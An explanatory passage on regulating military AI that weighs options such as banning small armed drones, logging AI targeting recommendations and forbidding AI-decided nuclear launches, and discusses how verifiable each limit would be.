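*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) focuses on autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. This focus would exclude older homing weapons and simplify the definition. But outsiders could not easily tell which weapons used AI, and Bode and Huelss warn that comparatively "stupid" autonomous weapons already need attention.

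**Small armed drones.** Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that rivals can see, such as size, range or payload. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. Such a ban would be much easier to verify, but it has almost no chance while Russia and Ukraine both depend on these drones.

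A more realistic rule for AI-enabled targeting might require armies to log what the software recommended, what information it used and who approved the strike. Nunn takes this idea from the CCW protocol on explosives left behind by war, which requires armies to record and share information about what they fired. Armies would keep most logs secret, and logging would not prevent a bad strike, but it would let investigators establish whether outdated intelligence, the software or a hurried officer was to blame for a strike such as the one on Minab.

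**Nuclear launch.** A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons fits the record best. Only nine states would have to agree, the basic rule is simple, and the United States, China, Britain and France have already promised to keep humans in control. But a rival probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command systems, according to Scharre and Lamberth. A leader could also formally keep the promise by making the launch decision while relying entirely on a warning produced by software. Some governments may want automation so they can retaliate if a surprise attack kills their leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that purpose in the 1980s, though its designers reportedly left the final launch order to officers in a bunker.
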